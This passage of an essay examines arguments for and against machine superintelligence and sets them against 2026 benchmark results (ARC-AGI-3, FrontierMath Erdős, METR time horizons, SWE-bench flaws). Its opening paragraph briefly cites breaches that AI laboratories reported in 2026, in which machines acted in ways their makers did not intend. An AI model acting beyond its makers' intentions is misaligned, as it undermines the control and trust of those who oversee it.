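Jaeger's point about goals depends heavily on his definition of general intelligence, which includes the ability to set one's own goals. By that definition, a machine that outdid every scientist at problems people gave it would still lack general intelligence, though it could be superintelligent by Bostrom's definition. A surgeon is no less skilled for operating to meet the patient's goals, and a chess program can win without wanting to. A machine can also act in ways its makers didn't intend without having goals of its own in Jaeger's sense, as the breaches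 that AI laboratories reported in 2026 illustrate.

He also writes that a purely symbolic system has no room for double meanings, but language models can explain puns and ask which meaning a user intended. Software, unlike an organism, can survive being stored, erased and reloaded. He takes this as a sign that a program has nothing at stake, but the same property lets the owner of one capable system run thousands of copies.

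Jaeger grants that algorithms beat people at chess, scheduling and long proofs, and that a program can simulate self-production. He thinks that if anyone creates AGI, it will come from a biology laboratory. His argument applies only to algorithms, so it allows for an artificial mind made of living material. It is most convincing about work in which the hard part is deciding which question to ask. People still do much of the deciding for machines, and good performance on well-defined test questions is weak evidence that machines could decide alone.

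### Gödel's theorem and the human mathematician

The philosopher John Lucas in 1961 and the mathematician Roger Penrose in two books, from 1989 and 1994, argued that mathematicians can see truths that no computer can prove. They relied on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. It concerns formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. In its usual modern form, the theorem applies to any system F that meets three conditions:

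- a program can list all its theorems;
- it includes basic arithmetic;
- it is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation.

For every such F there is a statement about whole numbers that F can neither prove nor disprove. Gödel showed how to construct a statement G that amounts to "F does not prove this statement". If F proved G, then F could also confirm that the proof exists, which would contradict G. A consistent F therefore doesn't prove G, which is what G states, so G is true. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent F also can't prove its own consistency.

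Lucas and Penrose's argument, simplified, has three steps:

1. Suppose a system F proves exactly the mathematical statements that I can establish.
2. F can't prove its statement G.
3. I can see that G is true.

So I can do something that F can't, and no program captures my mathematical ability.

The third step is the weak one. The reasoning about G shows only this:

if F is consistent, then G is true

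F can also prove that if F is consistent, then G is true. To conclude that G is true, I have to know that F is consistent. But F is supposed to match my mathematical ability, so I would have to know that my mathematical reasoning never leads to a contradiction. People can be badly wrong about this. Gottlob Frege spent years building a logical foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it. Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to me if my reasoning is inconsistent, and if my reasoning is consistent and matches F, the second theorem implies that I can't prove its consistency.

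Penrose replied that mathematicians correct their mistakes and that the methods they all accept on reflection are sound. Most mathematicians do trust those methods, but their trust doesn't prove the methods consistent. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf pointed out in 1967 that a person might be a consistent program without being able to find out which one. The argument therefore shows at most that a person couldn't both know which program matched their abilities and prove that program consistent. Fjelland goes too far in writing that Penrose "showed" human thinking to be basically non-algorithmic.

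Penrose proposed that brains could exceed computers because unknown quantum physics acts in microtubules, which are tiny tubes inside cells. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that the required quantum states would last about 10⁻¹³ seconds, roughly a ten-billionth of the millisecond or so a neuron takes to fire. Supporters of the proposal dispute Tegmark's assumptions, but nobody has shown that such states contribute to mathematical thought.

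Gödel's theorem would matter little to superintelligence in any case. It limits what a consistent system can prove, but an AI system can also guess, make mistakes and correct them, as mathematicians do. A language model can contradict itself even if the computer running it follows the rules of arithmetic perfectly. Alan Turing made a similar point in 1947, before Lucas and Penrose wrote, when he said that we shouldn't expect a machine to be both intelligent and infallible. To surpass human mathematicians, a machine would need to prove more and better theorems than they do, which it could do while leaving infinitely many truths unproved.

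### Continuous brains and digital computers

A neuron's voltage can take any value within a range, and the neuron can fire at any moment. A digital computer stores each value with a limited number of digits and updates it in steps. Klatzmann and Doerig describe how some biological naturalists argue from this difference. If the brain is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in its state grow quickly, even a minute rounding error will eventually make a digital copy's state diverge from the brain's.

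A simple chaotic rule shows what gets lost. Start with a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly apply:

next x = 4x(1 − x)

Small errors double at each step on average. An ordinary computer stores about 16 decimal digits, so after 50 or 60 steps its value of x is unrelated to the exact one. But the computer still gets the overall pattern right. For almost any starting value, the exact sequence spends a third of its time below 0.25, and a computer running the rule for 100,000 steps gets very nearly the same share. Klatzmann and Doerig make the same point about weather. Small errors soon ruin a forecast for a particular day, but climate models can still capture how storms form and how large they grow.

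A digital copy of a person's brain might therefore fail to predict what that person will say next Tuesday and still be as intelligent as they are. A slightly hotter cup of morning coffee might also change what the person says, without making them less intelligent.

Noise explains why the missing digits probably don't matter. Heat constantly disturbs the voltage of a neuron, and synapses often fail to release neurotransmitter when a spike arrives. If thinking depended on the thirtieth digit of a voltage, these disturbances would ruin it. For a continuous signal with random noise of the usual bell-curve kind, Claude Shannon's theory of information limits what each measurement can carry:

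bits per measurement ≤ ½ log₂(1 + signal power / noise power)

If the signal is typically 100 times as large as the noise, the ratio of their powers is 10,000, and each measurement carries at most about 6.6 bits. The factor of 100 is only an illustration, but even a factor of a million would give only about 20 bits, and computers routinely use 32 or 64. A simulation can also be precise enough in time, because its steps can be shorter than the tiny timing differences people use to locate sounds.

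Theorists have also studied continuous machines without noise. In 1994 Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that idealised networks can compute things no ordinary computer can if their weights are exact numbers with infinitely many digits. The extra power comes from information hidden in those digits. Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen showed in 1998 that, with common kinds of noise, such a network is no more powerful than a computer with a fixed, finite memory. In *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?*, Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026) point out that proofs that a physical system's behaviour is undecidable rely on infinities or unlimited precision, and that it isn't known whether nature contains either. They think researchers should take non-algorithmic accounts of the mind seriously, but no one has yet found a mental ability that depends on a non-algorithmic process.

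The philosopher Dorothea Olkowski argues in *The brain is not a computer* that the brain's signals are too chemical, too slow and too entangled with the body to fit the yes-or-no logic of a digital computer. Her main subject is consciousness, which she traces to the brainstem and to emotion. As an argument about ability, her objection rests on confusing the code with what it represents. A computer stores a hormone level in binary digits just as it stores a temperature, and slow signals, like gene regulation, add little to the computing required.

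The brain may well not be a computer. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands discuss the Watt governor, a device with spinning weights that controls the speed of a steam engine. It does no calculations, yet a computer can model it. They add that a governor that worked by calculation would perform much worse than the mechanical one. This is the more practical form of the analogue argument, that physics can do efficiently what a digital machine does very inefficiently. Superinteressante gives the example of a simulation of 9 million neurons of mouse cortex, which took the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku 32 seconds to reproduce one second of activity. But a superintelligent machine wouldn't have to be digital. If continuous physics turned out to be essential to intelligence, that would be a reason to switch to analogue chips, which engineers can build.

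## Whether a machine has to resemble a brain to surpass one

The argument from the brain also depends on its fourth premise, that a machine can surpass humans at every task only if it works the way the brain does.

### Aeroplanes and birds

The standard reply is that aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. A bird's wings provide both the lift that holds it up and the thrust that drives it forward. In 1799 the English engineer George Cayley designed an aircraft with fixed wings for lift and a separate mechanism for thrust. Modern aeroplanes use the same arrangement, and they can fly faster and higher than any bird and carry more. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig make the comparison in their standard AI textbook, where they say that aeronautical engineers don't try to build machines that could fool pigeons.

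Eliezer Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017) explains why engineers can find designs that nature missed. Evolution reaches a design only through a series of small changes. Animals don't have steel bones or wheels because no such series leads easily to them, but engineers can build skyscrapers with steel and put wheels on cars.

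These examples disprove the general rule that a machine must copy a natural mechanism to outdo it. They don't show that intelligence resembles flight in this respect, and there are two reasons for doubt. One is that engineers understand flight. For a wing moving through air:

lift = ½ × air density × speed² × wing area × lift coefficient

The lift coefficient depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the air. Doubling the speed gives four times the lift, so an aircraft flying twice as fast can carry the same weight on a quarter of the wing area. Engineers know they can do without feathers and muscles because neither appears in the lift formula. Nobody has a comparable formula for intelligence, so nobody can say in advance which parts of the brain a machine needs.

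The other reason is that aeroplanes surpass birds only at some kinds of flying. No 30-gram aircraft can dart through a wood, land on a twig and get its energy from seeds. A superintelligence would have to surpass people across a broad range of thinking, so a machine that surpassed them only at some kinds might not qualify.

### The only working example

The brain is the only thing we know of with general intelligence, so it is reasonable to worry that engineers who depart far from it will miss something. Anthony Zador and a large group of neuroscientists and AI researchers argued in 2023 that AI still needs more ideas from the brain. They pointed to the ability to move about and deal with an unpredictable world, which people share with other animals and evolution refined for hundreds of millions of years before language appeared. Srikanth Ramaswamy's attempts to add neuromodulators to artificial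 networks rest on a similar expectation.

That is a good reason to study the brain, but the fourth premise makes a much stronger claim. A single example can't show which of its features are essential, because it has all of them. Comparisons among animals help a little. Crows make tools and plan ahead with brains that lack the six-layered cortex found in mammals, so those abilities don't require that feature of the human brain. But crows still think with living neurons, and they are much less intelligent than people.

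### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives a general argument for superintelligence that doesn't depend on any particular technology. David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, defines "AI" as a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" as one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" is as far beyond the cleverest human as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argues:

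1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

So there will be AI++. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise also assumes that no disaster, lack of interest or deliberate prevention gets in the way.

Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The evolutionary argument is that an unthinking process produced human intelligence, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it too, and faster. He acknowledges that evolution may have needed extraordinary luck. The emulation argument is that the brain is a machine whose parts obey physical laws, that people will eventually be able to simulate those parts closely, and that the simulation would behave roughly as a person does.

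The emulation argument weakens the case from the brain. If intelligence depends on the brain's workings, engineers can try to copy them, and a sceptic has to explain why they will always fail. Chalmers adds that the copy need not be an ordinary computer. If Penrose were right that the brain uses unknown quantum processes, engineers could try to build a device that uses them too.

For the second premise, Chalmers relies on an "extendible" method, his term for one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Machine learning is probably extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Emulation alone probably isn't, because a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Emulation would have to help in some other way, such as by running on faster hardware or letting researchers experiment with changes to the copy.

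The third premise comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. Its successor would be better still, and so on. This works only if a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations:

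1.1⁴⁹ ≈ 107

Chalmers recognises that the gains may shrink instead. In his example, a 10% improvement leads to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on:

1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × ... ≈ 1.21

Intelligence then levels off 21% above where it started. But shrinking gains don't always lead to a ceiling. If they fall more slowly, with each generation's gain equal to 10% divided by the generation's number (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), intelligence grows without limit, though it takes about 620 generations to double.

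Bostrom's definition of superintelligence is less demanding than AI++, so a machine could meet it even if the third premise fails.

In 2010 Chalmers thought human-level AI more likely than not before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years.

### Which human limits a machine would share

Some limits on human thought come from our bodies. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres a second, while signals in a cable travel at about 200 million metres a second. Brain size is limited because a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, but a data centre can be as large as a field. Most of what people know is lost when they die, and MIRI points out that every new person starts learning from scratch, whereas a computer can copy what another has learned.

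People also combine their abilities inefficiently, because they have to communicate mostly through speech and writing. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, won a game against thousands of people who discussed their moves in an online forum with the help of four strong young players. MIRI takes this as a sign that matching the combined thinking of a thousand people wouldn't require a thousand times one brain's computing power. One game is weak evidence, and scientists do solve problems together that none could solve alone. But copies of one program could certainly share information much faster than people can.

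Other limits apply to any thinker. No signal travels faster than light, and erasing information takes energy. Chaos limits how far ahead anyone can forecast the weather. Thinking faster wouldn't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years. Some tasks also leave little room for improvement. A careful player never has to lose at noughts and crosses, so a superintelligence could do no better than draw against one.

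The human brain developed under many restrictions specific to it, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if it were also close to the limits that apply to everything. MIRI suggests testing any argument for a ceiling on intelligence by applying it to chimpanzees. Their brains are about a third the size of ours, and no chimpanzee has come near building a rocket, yet it would have been a mistake to infer that no primate could. Chalmers likewise sees little reason to think that people are as intelligent as a system could be, or that engineers could reach exactly the human level and go no further. These are arguments from plausibility and don't show how to surpass human intelligence, but a sceptic who puts the ceiling at the human level needs a positive reason for placing it there.

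### Copying the brain itself

Brain emulation would copy far more than the brain's surface. The largest detailed attempt so far is the mouse cortex simulation on the supercomputer Fugaku, which Rin Kuriyama, Kaaya Akira and colleagues presented in November 2025. It had 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, according to the website of Neulite, the program that ran it. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute in Seattle, one of the researchers, told GeekWire (2025) that they divided each neuron into hundreds of compartments. The simulation ran up to 32 times slower than a living cortex, and Arkhipov said that simulations this detailed are often thousands of times slower.

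The simulation reproduces electrical activity. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes it as a cortex in its resting state, with ions flowing and voltages fluctuating inside each cell. It doesn't reproduce learning, because the connections never change. Arkhipov also listed neuromodulators and detailed sensory input as missing, and warned that such a model isn't necessarily "complete or accurate".

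Two further simplifications in the simulation matter for the argument from the brain. It uses what Neulite's website calls the "perisomatic" model of a neuron. In the Allen Institute's models of this type, the active electrical machinery sits around the cell body and the dendrites conduct signals passively, so these models can't produce the dendritic calcium spikes that Gidon and colleagues recorded. The wiring is also partly a statistical estimate, because no one has traced every connection in a mouse's cortex. The researchers drew on an atlas of how regions of the mouse brain connect.

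In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to build a model in which each neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses charge and fires at a threshold. When they stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts became active, and experiments on living flies confirmed most of the predictions they tested. The model treats all neurons as electrically alike and leaves out learning, hunger and many chemical signals. The mouse model has detailed cells, but its wiring is estimated.

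RIKEN, the Japanese institute that runs Fugaku, reports a larger simulation, with 45 billion neurons and 35 trillion synapses, that reproduced two kinds of brain wave seen at rest. It had about half as many neurons as a human brain, but fewer than 800 synapses per neuron. Reproducing brain waves is also a weak test, because very different networks can produce them. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry* describes a more demanding test, in which researchers compared a model of part of a rat's cortex, with 4.2 million neurons simulated in detail, against a range of experimental findings.

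For a human brain, computing power would be a serious obstacle at this level of detail. Fugaku can perform at most 4.42 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, so one simulated second of mouse cortex took up to 1.4 × 10¹⁹. The human cortex has about 21 billion neurons, some 2,300 times as many. If the cost rises in proportion, running it at normal speed would take up to:

1.4 × 10¹⁹ × 2,300 ≈ 3 × 10²² FLOP per second

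That is about 30 million times Carlsmith's central estimate, which is for doing the brain's work and not for simulating its physics.

The lack of data may be harder to overcome. In 2024 researchers at Harvard and Google published a detailed map of one cubic millimetre of human cortex. The map took up 1.4 million gigabytes. A whole brain is more than a million times as large, and a map of its wiring wouldn't record how strongly each synapse acts or how it changes with experience. Emulation therefore supports Chalmers's claim that human-level machines are possible, but it gives much weaker support to any claim that they are near.

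### Chollet on brains and their surroundings

Even if machines reach the human level, progress beyond it might be slow. François Chollet, who created the widely used neural network library Keras, argued in 2017 that an "intelligence explosion" of the kind Good described is impossible. His central claim, as MIRI's reply quotes it, is that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing and a culture as well as a brain. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and children who grow up without human company don't acquire language. Improving the brain alone would therefore soon stop helping, much as speeding up the conveyor belt doesn't by itself raise a factory's output.

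Chollet also cites the no-free-lunch theorem as proof that general intelligence doesn't exist. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called this use of the theorem "not a promising sign", since it concerns random problems. MIRI makes the point with a simple rule for predicting coin tosses, due to Laplace. After M heads and N tails:

chance of heads next = (M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule gives about a 67% chance of heads on the next flip. It adapts to a coin with any bias, so it is more general than a rule that always gives 73%. A person is more general still, because they can also notice a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails, which Laplace's rule doesn't take into account. These predictors differ in generality even though none of them can beat chance on a fair coin. Likewise, people can solve problems that no octopus can, such as how to stay alive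 on the Moon.

Chollet also argues that people with exceptionally high IQs don't achieve correspondingly exceptional things, which suggests that circumstances hold them back more than their brains do. MIRI replies that all humans have nearly the same kind of brain. Nobody has one 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster, so we can't infer from differences among people what such a brain would achieve. AlphaGo Zero went well beyond the range of human ability in Go.

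Chollet's argument about learning from the world is stronger. MIRI is right that needing some experience doesn't mean needing a lot, but that doesn't settle how much is needed, and in fields such as medicine experience comes slowly.

His last argument is that many systems already improve themselves without explosive growth. Better factory robots help build better factory robots, and science produces tools for more science, yet bottlenecks and opposing forces keep progress roughly linear. MIRI answers that the world economy has grown exponentially, but broadly agrees with him about recent science. It blames badly run institutions, without giving evidence that they are the main cause, and wouldn't expect them to hamper a single machine.

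Chollet did not rule out superintelligence in his essay, where he wrote, "It is civilization as a whole that will create superhuman AI". He denied that such an AI could develop one greater than itself, but expected civilisation to keep improving AI with that AI's help. The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that his research lab, NDEA, now aims to build AI that improves through experience and is as inventive as human programmers.

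### Thorstad on growth

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) makes a more careful case for slow growth. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, disputes the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad says this claim needs extraordinary evidence because rapid growth usually slows. For example, a famous model from 1960 projected an infinite human population by 2026, but population growth has since slowed.

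Thorstad thinks Chalmers's evidence falls far short. Chalmers mentions that Alan Turing, who was only somewhat more able than an average person, designed a computer when others designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that one episode from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, can't show that gains will continue through many generations. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but worse at designing machines. Both objections seem right.

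Bottlenecks are another reason for doubt. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest doesn't change, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

If p is 90%, the whole process can run at most ten times faster, even if s is infinite. MIRI guesses that AI researchers who thought a thousand times faster, but had only ordinary computers, would make progress about 50 times faster. By this formula, thinking would have to account for about 98% of the work. If waiting for experiments takes up a tenth of the work, MIRI's guess is at least five times too high.

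Thorstad adds that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs. How much this shows depends on the scale. Chess ratings predict a player's share of the points from the difference in ratings, d:

expected share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In chess, a lead of 400 Elo points means odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of 800 means 100 to 1. A steady rise in rating therefore multiplies the odds of winning, and such a rise was enough for chess programs to surpass every human player. Chalmers warned that growth can look explosive on one measure of intelligence and gradual on another.

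Thorstad's best evidence is that good ideas become harder to find. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteen-fold, and the industry had to spend far more to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip. Thorstad argues that the difficulty comes from the problems themselves, so machines would face it too.

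They would, but machines could also increase the number of researchers. *Rebooting the Singularity* responds to recent critics by defending a version of the hypothesis in which progress is rapid after AI systems begin to contribute to AI research. Suppose each doubling of performance lets developers run twice as many AI researchers, and the first doubling takes a year. If every doubling needs one and a half times as much research as the one before, the next takes nine months and the one after that about seven. If every doubling needs three times as much, they take 18 months and then 27. Ideas become harder to find in both cases, but growth still speeds up in the first.

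Thorstad's own figure for chips is on the fast side of that line. An eighteen-fold fall over about 21 doublings means that each doubling needed only about 14% more research than the last. But the calculation leaves out bottlenecks, which are severe for chips because a new factory takes years to build. Thorstad also grants that diminishing returns may not greatly threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge. His argument against a machine thousands of times more intelligent than people is therefore much stronger than his argument against one that merely outperforms the best of them.

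## What measured performance says about the predicted limits

Several sceptical arguments imply that machines will fail at particular kinds of work. Landgrebe and Smith expect failure wherever a situation differs from the training material. Jaeger argues that deciding what matters requires being alive, which implies that machines should do worse on open-ended work than on set problems. The argument from tacit knowledge implies that machines will struggle with physical skills, and the arguments from diminishing returns imply that progress will slow. In 2026 researchers had results on all of these predictions, mostly from benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with fixed scoring rules.

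### Why a high score can mislead

Landgrebe and Smith think rising scores show mainly that developers have become good at raising scores. Their chief example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real faults in open-source software. A model has to repair each fault, and the repair counts if it passes the project's own automatic tests. Leading models scored close to 80%. In February 2026 OpenAI announced it would stop reporting results on this benchmark. Its staff had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed, and found that 59.4% of them had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. Some tests rejected correct repairs. Models from several developers could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

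These two faults push scores in opposite directions. Tests that reject correct repairs lower a model's score. If all 82 flawed problems had such tests, even a perfect programmer would score only 418 out of 500, or 84%. Benchmark contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in the training data, can raise the score by letting a model memorise solutions. A model that can really solve half of all problems, but has memorised the answers to 20 out of 100, will score 20 + 0.5 × 80 = 60%. Given the audit's findings, a score near 80% could be too high or too low.

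Landgrebe and Smith contrast the older test with SWE-bench Pro, which they say uses commercial code unavailable to the public. Leading models scored about 23% on SWE-bench Pro when it came out in 2025, while comparable models scored over 70% on the older test. They acknowledge that some of the gap arises because the newer test has longer and harder tasks. The 23% is also a result for 2025 models, so it is weak evidence about later ones.

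Contamination affects tests of knowledge too. In one study that Landgrebe and Smith cite, researchers hid a wrong option in multiple-choice questions, and some commercial models could guess the missing words. This is hard to explain unless the models had seen the questions before. A review of 55 studies found no method that detects contamination reliably in all settings.

Scores based on human votes can be distorted in a different way. On Chatbot Arena, users choose the better of two anonymous replies. Some companies privately entered many versions of a model and published only the best result. Even if ten versions are equally good, the luckiest will score above its true level. When other AI models are the judges, they tend to favour longer replies and replies with citations, whether or not the content is correct. Landgrebe and Smith see all this as an example of Goodhart's law, the principle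 that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

They don't claim that bad benchmarks prove their thesis. They write that a compromised test "does not show that capability is absent", and that models still make measurable, though smaller, progress on tests that resist contamination. They also say language models are very effective at writing software if people review the output carefully. Their criticism is a good reason to give more weight to tests whose answers a model can't have memorised. Two tests from 2026 nearly meet that standard.

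### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to find out what each action does, work out what counts as winning, and plan a way through a series of levels. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The games assume only basic knowledge that everyone has, and people can solve all of them. ARC Prize, an organisation that François Chollet co-founded, makes the games and does not publish the ones used for the official scores.

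ARC Prize set a human standard by testing about 500 members of the public who were not selected for skill at puzzles. The standard for each level is the median number of actions among the people who finished. The benchmark scores players on how few actions they need as well as whether they succeed, so trying everything at random earns a low score.

When the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark came out in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two other models from that spring. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

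Astra also scored 99.9% with a different harness, the software that connects a model to the test and determines what information it keeps between moves. In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses conversations that would otherwise be too long for the model to process. Users can also set how much reasoning the model does before each reply.

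| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than without the adapter at maximum effort, according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. This suggests that Astra failed in the Standard harness mostly because it lost track of what it had found out, and seldom because the games were too hard.

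The Standard figure is the right one for comparing models, because every company's model is tested under the same conditions. TNW warns that a widely shared comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, mixed the two harnesses. The choice of harness can make a large difference even for one model. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the effect of the same two features on its earlier models. For comparing a machine with a person, though, the adapter seems at least as fair, since people remember their earlier moves. ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness.

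With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on this measure for longer. This partly answers the complaint about sample efficiency, because Astra learned each new game from less experience of it than a typical person needed. But it had already trained on far more material than any person reads in a lifetime. The run that scored 99.9% also cost $18,817, which would pay for about 1,470 human attempts at a game at ARC Prize's rate.

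ARC-AGI-3 is a fair test of the prediction that machines can't cope with unfamiliar rules, and by September it was clear that the 0.50% score in March didn't show a permanent limit. But the test doesn't cover everything sceptics mean by novelty. Each game has fixed rules and goals. Developers can also practise on the public games and invent similar ones, so the general format may be familiar to a model even if a particular game isn't. ARC Prize says that the games don't represent the open-endedness of the real world, and it doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

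### Problems that nobody had solved

An unsolved mathematical problem has no published solution for a model to memorise. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents a benchmark of 68 problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied, all still open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, picked them from the 652 still unsolved. He wanted problems that would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved them.

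A model must write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, so that a computer can check every step. This rules out weak judging as well as leaked answers. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with 72 hours, $300 of computing and no internet access.

Epoch AI ran five models on 68 problems. GPT-6 Astra solved two and the other models solved none. Astra's two solutions cost $218 and $247 and took 15 and 16 hours, respectively. In further attempts, some with bigger budgets, Astra solved three more. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, also reports that 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining problems all failed. Reaching the five solutions cost over $220,000 in total.

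One of the later three dates from 1931, and Erdős called it "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different sum. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 has this property, and so does 3, 5, 6, 7, which manages with a smaller largest number. Erdős conjectured that for a set of n numbers, the largest number N can't fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ:

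N ≥ c × 2ⁿ, for some fixed c > 0

For the two sets above, N/2ⁿ is 0.5 and about 0.44. Mathematicians had found sets for which it was about 0.22. Astra proved that larger sets can make it arbitrarily close to zero, so the conjecture is false.

Landgrebe and Smith expect machines to fail at tasks their training material doesn't cover, and these proofs were absent from Astra's. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), no model it had evaluated by late October had a published knowledge cutoff later than June 2026, when all the problems were still unsolved. Adamczewski and Bloom caution that solving such a problem doesn't guarantee important new ideas, because even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to a known method that everyone had missed.

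Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics has exact and unchanging rules, so success there is no evidence that machines can handle complex systems. But then they would have to specify which new situations machines will fail in, since novelty alone evidently doesn't make them fail.

The 3% score is low partly because the problems are hard. Until August 2026 mathematicians had solved none of them, though many had worked on some of them for decades. Having to write the proofs in Lean also lowers the score. When an OpenAI model settled another of Erdős's problems in May 2026, its proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

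By 29 October, people and AI systems had together solved 17 of the 68 problems. Many of these solutions came from OpenAI, which released over 700 proofs that month. The 17 aren't comparable with the 2 from Epoch AI's controlled run, because they come from work with unknown budgets and an unknown number of failures. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that people announce AI's successes in mathematics but not its failures.

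Solving problems is also only part of a mathematician's work. Adamczewski and Bloom note that finding the right question is often harder. Their benchmark supplies the questions, so it barely tests Jaeger's argument, which is about deciding what matters.

### How long a task can a machine finish?

METR, a research organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures progress on long work by a model's "time horizon". It first times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. In a simple form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is:

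p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Task length is measured by how long a person would take, so a model with a 40-hour horizon may finish a 40-hour task much sooner.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists METR's horizon values: 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). In November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information and reports that GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about a working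 week and that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months.

METR's staff have warned readers not to take such figures too literally. Their range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and one of them called the measurement "extremely noisy". If the model's true horizon was 5 hours, a rise to 40 would be an eightfold gain, and if it was 66, there was no gain. The measurement was noisy because the best models could do nearly all the tasks METR had. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* called values above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks then available. The November report added much longer tasks, but it relies on estimates of how long those would take a person.

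The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones are hardly more difficult for AI, so raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Much of the rise from GPT-4 to o1 fell within that easier range. The later rise from 40 minutes to 12 hours was above that range, so Fithian's finding gives no reason to discount it.

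Success half the time is a low standard for most jobs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of the AI industry, makes this objection in his blog post *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, arguing that a graph that requires only 50% success doesn't address reliability at all. If h is 40 hours and b is 1 in the formula, the model succeeds 80% of the time on 10-hour tasks, 95% of the time on 2-hour tasks, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 24 minutes. METR also publishes horizons for 80% success, which are much shorter but have grown at a similar rate.

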